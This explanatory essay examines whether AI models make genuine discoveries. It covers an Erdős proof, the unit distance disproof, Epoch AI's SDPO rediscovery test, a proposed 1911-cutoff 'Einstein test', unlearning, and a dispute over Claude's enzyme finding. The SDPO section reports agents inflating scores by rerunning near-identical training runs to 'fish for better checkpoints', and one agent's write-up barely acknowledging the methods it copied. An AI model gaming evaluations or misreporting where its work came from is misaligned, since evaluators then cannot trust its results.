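The prompt contained more than the problem, although Physics World states that Price gave the model nothing else. A user posted the prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a Hacker News discussion that pr337h4m started. The prompt described the task as a test of "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" and ended with a reminder that the argument might need such elements. It also asked for a proof or a disproof and included an instruction not to search the internet, but did not mention that the problem was open.

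The request for novelty may have steered the model away from the usual opening. It could have done this even if the model was choosing among remembered methods, by making the less common ones more likely to be chosen. Running the same problem with and without the request would show how much it mattered.

People also improved the proof before most readers saw it. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. One participant on Bloom's page complained that AI proofs, including this one, have too much detail on routine steps and too little emphasis on the most original ones. The model supplied the von Mangoldt weights and the bound, but the general theory of upward and downward chains is largely the work of the mathematicians who studied its proof, so they deserve part of the credit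 for the later results.

Arb's runs don't remove the other selection effect, the choice of problem. Price often gave Erdős problems to AI models, and #1196 became famous because this attempt succeeded. Eight claimed proofs in ten runs suggest that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve this problem reliably, but not that it could find a new approach to a typical open problem.

### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a more famous conjecture of Erdős, from 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give many more, with an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)). The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ. Will Sawin of Princeton University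 later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model extended an existing representation instead of replacing it. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with whole a and b. The model used larger number systems of the same general kind and let their complexity grow without limit. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the crucial ideas to earlier papers in number theory but presents this unlimited growth as new. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own.

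He thinks people missed it because they would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalising the grid, and know the right parts of number theory. Timothy Gowers admits that he never thought to look for a disproof. The belief that the conjecture was true was a constraint that solvers had to drop, much like the rules of arithmetic in the matchstick puzzles.

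Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first two hints for the unit distance problem are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. A similar list for #1196 might contain only "use Lubell's method" and "weight the divisors by Λ". Both lists are short, but the hints for #1196 lead away from the approach specialists had used, while the second hint for the unit distance problem starts from Erdős's own construction. #1196 is therefore the better example of reframing, although the unit distance disproof is the greater mathematical achievement.

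The unit distance model's reasoning contains a clearer record of its change of direction. Alon and colleagues quote a passage that suggests the enormous complexity of some algebraic arrangements might be a source of counterexamples, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

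## Rediscovery tests in which the answer is withheld

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5.4 Pro had read something close to its proof of #1196. A rediscovery test tries to settle that question before the model starts work. The tester picks a known result, makes sure the model hasn't seen it, and asks the model to find it.

A failure on an open problem may only mean that the problem is too hard for anyone, or that the conjecture is false. A rediscovery test avoids this ambiguity because people have already solved the problem, and graders can compare the model's answer with theirs. First Proof's unpublished problems work in much the same way. The hard part is making sure that the model hasn't seen the answer, which testers try to do in several ways.

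### A training method from January 2026

The simplest way to withhold the answer is to choose a result that appeared after the model's training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind, InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a way of training language models that worked as well as a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

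SDPO improves on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learning to write code gets a single number for each attempt. If the program crashes, the number might be 0, which doesn't show which line was wrong. But as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, points out, the computer often returns an error message too. SDPO gives this message to the same model, which then acts as what *Test-Time Self-Distillation* calls a "self-teacher". The message changes the model's next-token predictions, and training moves the predictions it makes without the message towards these better-informed ones. A failed attempt can therefore provide a training signal at every token.

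The human invention of SDPO was arguably a reapplication of *distillation*, the already standard technique of training one model to imitate another's predictions. The new idea was that a model with feedback could teach the same model without it. SDPO is therefore a reasonable target for a rediscovery test, because an agent could know all the components without having seen them combined.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide when to stop. Their methods had to beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch AI compared the improvement with SDPO's:

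share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

In a hypothetical example where the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

| Model | Access to SDPO | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Drew on older methods | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Devised a method that didn't help | 2% |
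| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Partly rebuilt SDPO | Best score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and gave up on it | Better than the older models, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Worked from the text | Below SDPO's |

Sol's figure would be 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower, so the 15% compares the two methods after similar amounts of time. Owen and Bye treat Fable 5's 2% as no improvement. That figure comes from the longer report, also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen (2026).

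Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of five identical runs will average about 1.2 points above the true figure, or 12% of the gain in the invented example. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Epoch AI excluded these false gains.

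Even Sol's 15% is poor evidence of invention. Owen and Bye think the improvement came from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, although its write-up barely acknowledged them. The score measures how well a method works, not where it came from, so an agent that got 100% by remembering some other obscure method would appear to have matched the human researchers. Epoch AI could trace the copying only because it had the agents' reasoning as well as their write-ups.

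### What it was worth to know the method

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. The term "SDPO" does not appear in Astra's account of its method, but Astra searched the starting code for it. An agent that had reached the idea independently would have no reason to search for that name, just as an independent solver of the Möbius problem would probably not have chosen Schwartz's labels. Owen and Bye conclude that memorisation accounted for most of Astra's score.

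The contrast with Sol suggests that knowing the method helped considerably. However, Astra is also newer and generally stronger, and might have beaten Sol on a method that neither had seen. Fable 5.1 differs from Fable 5 in the same two ways. To separate the two effects, a tester could give all four models a second target that none of them knew. If Astra's lead over Sol was smaller on that target, the reduction would be a rough estimate of how much knowing SDPO had helped.

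Giving Fable 5 the SDPO paper is a better control, because it changes the information available to the model while keeping the model the same. Having the full text differs slightly from having memorised the paper, since the text includes details the model might not recall. Those details should have made the task easier, but Fable 5 still didn't match the published result.

This makes the original failures harder to interpret. If an agent can fail even with the paper, an agent without it might have a good idea and fail to make it work. Suppose that an agent with the right idea succeeds only 30% of the time, and an agent without it never does. A failure is then 1.4 times as likely without the idea as with it (100% ÷ 70%), so it is very weak evidence that the agent lacked the idea. Fable 5.1, for example, started on a method it knew to be successful, got several bad results and abandoned it.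 An agent that had just invented SDPO would have had even less reason to persist.

The test would therefore be more informative if graders scored the ideas separately from the results. They could search an agent's notes for any proposal to let a model teach itself from feedback, even one that the agent dropped a few minutes later. First Proof's contributors made such comparisons possible by writing down their main idea in advance. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other inventions, which is necessary because one invention isn't enough to judge how a model does in general.

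AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies that used unpublished research, so the test didn't depend on training cutoffs. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents were bad at backing out of dead ends and responded uncreatively when a research design turned out to be flawed. Kaplan and Simon thought a solver must give up an approach that isn't working before finding a better representation, so these failures are more relevant to reframing than a low score alone. But two cases are very few, and poor judgement about what counts as publishable research also contributed to the agents' poor results.

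### A model that knows nothing after 1911

When a method is only a few months old, the training data contains many similar methods. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" with a much earlier cutoff. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test would involve training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

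General relativity is a good example of reframing, because it treats gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of as a force. But much of what Einstein needed was already in print by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and noted in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no weight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces, which Einstein learned from 1912 onwards with Marcel Grossmann's help. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. A model could therefore get much of the way to the theory by reapplying known ideas, and graders would have to decide how much of the theory it must produce.

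One prediction would make a good check. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity should bend a ray of starlight that just grazes it. The complete theory gives twice as much, because it also takes account of the curvature of space:

1911: angle = 2GM ÷ (c²R), or about 0.9 arcseconds

1915: angle = 4GM ÷ (c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. A model that retrieved the old calculation would give the smaller angle. Deriving the larger angle from curved space would be very strong evidence of a new representation, provided that the training data contained no later text.

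That condition is difficult to meet. A library may date a scanned book by its first edition when the scan includes an introduction from the 1950s, and a single misdated newspaper report of the 1919 eclipse could reveal the larger angle. The more surprising a success would be, the cleaner the data has to be. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of really deriving the theory. If there is one chance in 100 that the data contains a leak, and a model with the leak succeeds half the time, then a success is five times as likely to come from the leak as from a real derivation.

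The tester can leak the answer too. Asking a model to explain gravity as geometry gives away the reframing, and even a question about Mercury's orbit and falling observers would put together two clues that most physicists in 1911 had no reason to connect. The examples used to teach a model to answer questions may also introduce modern ideas if people or models write them today.

*History LLMs* (2025), by Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models of this general kind, trained from scratch on dated text with cutoffs that include 1913 and 1929. The team built them to study how people of the time thought, not to test for discoveries in physics. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens, while modern models of a similar size often train on trillions. A model that small would probably fail to derive general relativity from 1913 text, but it would probably also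 fail to follow a derivation it was shown. As with SDPO, failing to derive the theory would therefore be weak evidence about reframing. Much less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model now trains on, so this problem may be hard to fix.

### Taking a result out of a trained model

Another approach is to keep the modern model and remove a single result from it, which is called *unlearning*. Robert Yang proposed this as a test of discovery in *Unlearning-as-Ablation* (2025). The tester would remove a theorem, its rewordings, the lemmas that support it and any statements that imply it, then ask the model to derive the theorem from what remained. The tester could compare the same model before and after the removal. This would avoid the problem in Epoch AI's comparison of older and newer models, which differ in general ability as well as knowledge.

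It isn't obvious how much to remove. If the tester removes only the colouring proof for the chessboard with two missing corners, the model can still remember the same trick from a ten-by-ten board. Removing every colouring argument would also remove the one for the knight's tour, and perhaps some of the model's ability to reason about odd and even numbers. A model that then failed might have lost a tool it needed, rather than been unable to find a new representation. Testing it on other problems of similar difficulty would help show whether the removal had done wider damage.

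There is also good evidence that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the rest, which nobody could work out from the facts used for retraining. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in their weights.

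This is a serious problem for a rediscovery test, since a model that seems to have forgotten a theorem might recover it while reasoning at length, and the result would look like a derivation. Deeb and Roger's check can't be applied directly, because it relies on facts that nobody could infer and that must therefore have come from memory, whereas a model that produces a theorem may have either remembered or derived it.

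A tester could address this problem by removing some arbitrary details along with the theorem, such as its discoverer's name, the year and the original paper's notation. A model could not work these out by reasoning, so if it produced them with the proof, the removal would have failed. A proof in a different form and without these details would be fairly good evidence of a new derivation, although a model can also retain an argument without retaining who published it.

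### An enzyme system and a private account

All of these designs depend on knowing what a model has seen. A dispute over a biology finding shows how hard that can be to establish, even when the people involved are willing to discuss it.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents picked 3,500 candidate systems from these and wrote reports on 20.

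One of the 20 had three parts: a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. In Anthropic's laboratory, the row produced short RNA molecules when a virus infected bacteria, which suggests that it has some use, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

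Mario Rodríguez Mestre and his team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, and his private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own.

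According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage, Mestre at first wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denied it, saying that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he couldn't prove it. He now finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's description implies.

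The resemblance between the two findings does little to settle the matter. Anyone could find the DNA sequences in the database, the enzyme was already known, and one agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". Two groups studying the DNA around this enzyme closely could easily notice the same thing, much as ProofCouncil arrived at a proof like the contributors' unpublished one for First Proof's Problem 1. If Claude's reports contained an arbitrary detail from the drafts, such as a private name for the enzyme family or an uncorrected mistake, that would be much stronger evidence that Claude drew on them. But Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't check for such a detail.

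Anthropic's denial also doesn't address Mestre's later explanation, which doesn't involve his transcripts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors of Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says that people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, but how much the prompt contributed depends on its wording. An instruction to look for repeats beside reverse transcriptases would supply most of the idea, while one to look for anything odd would supply very little.

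Whoever is right, the finding seems to have been new to the literature, since Mestre hadn't published his. The dispute is about whether it was new to the model and how much the model contributed to it. The finding is also a weak candidate for reframing. According to *Media Monitor*, one biologist objected that spotting an unusual group of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The agents searched far more DNA than a person could read and judged which patterns looked interesting, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had to represent the problem in a new way.

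Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first gave Claude his drafts. If that model also picked out the repeats, it couldn't have learned about them from the drafts during training. Reusing the same prompt would still give the model whatever information the biologists had put into it, so someone who didn't know what the first search had found would need to write a new prompt.
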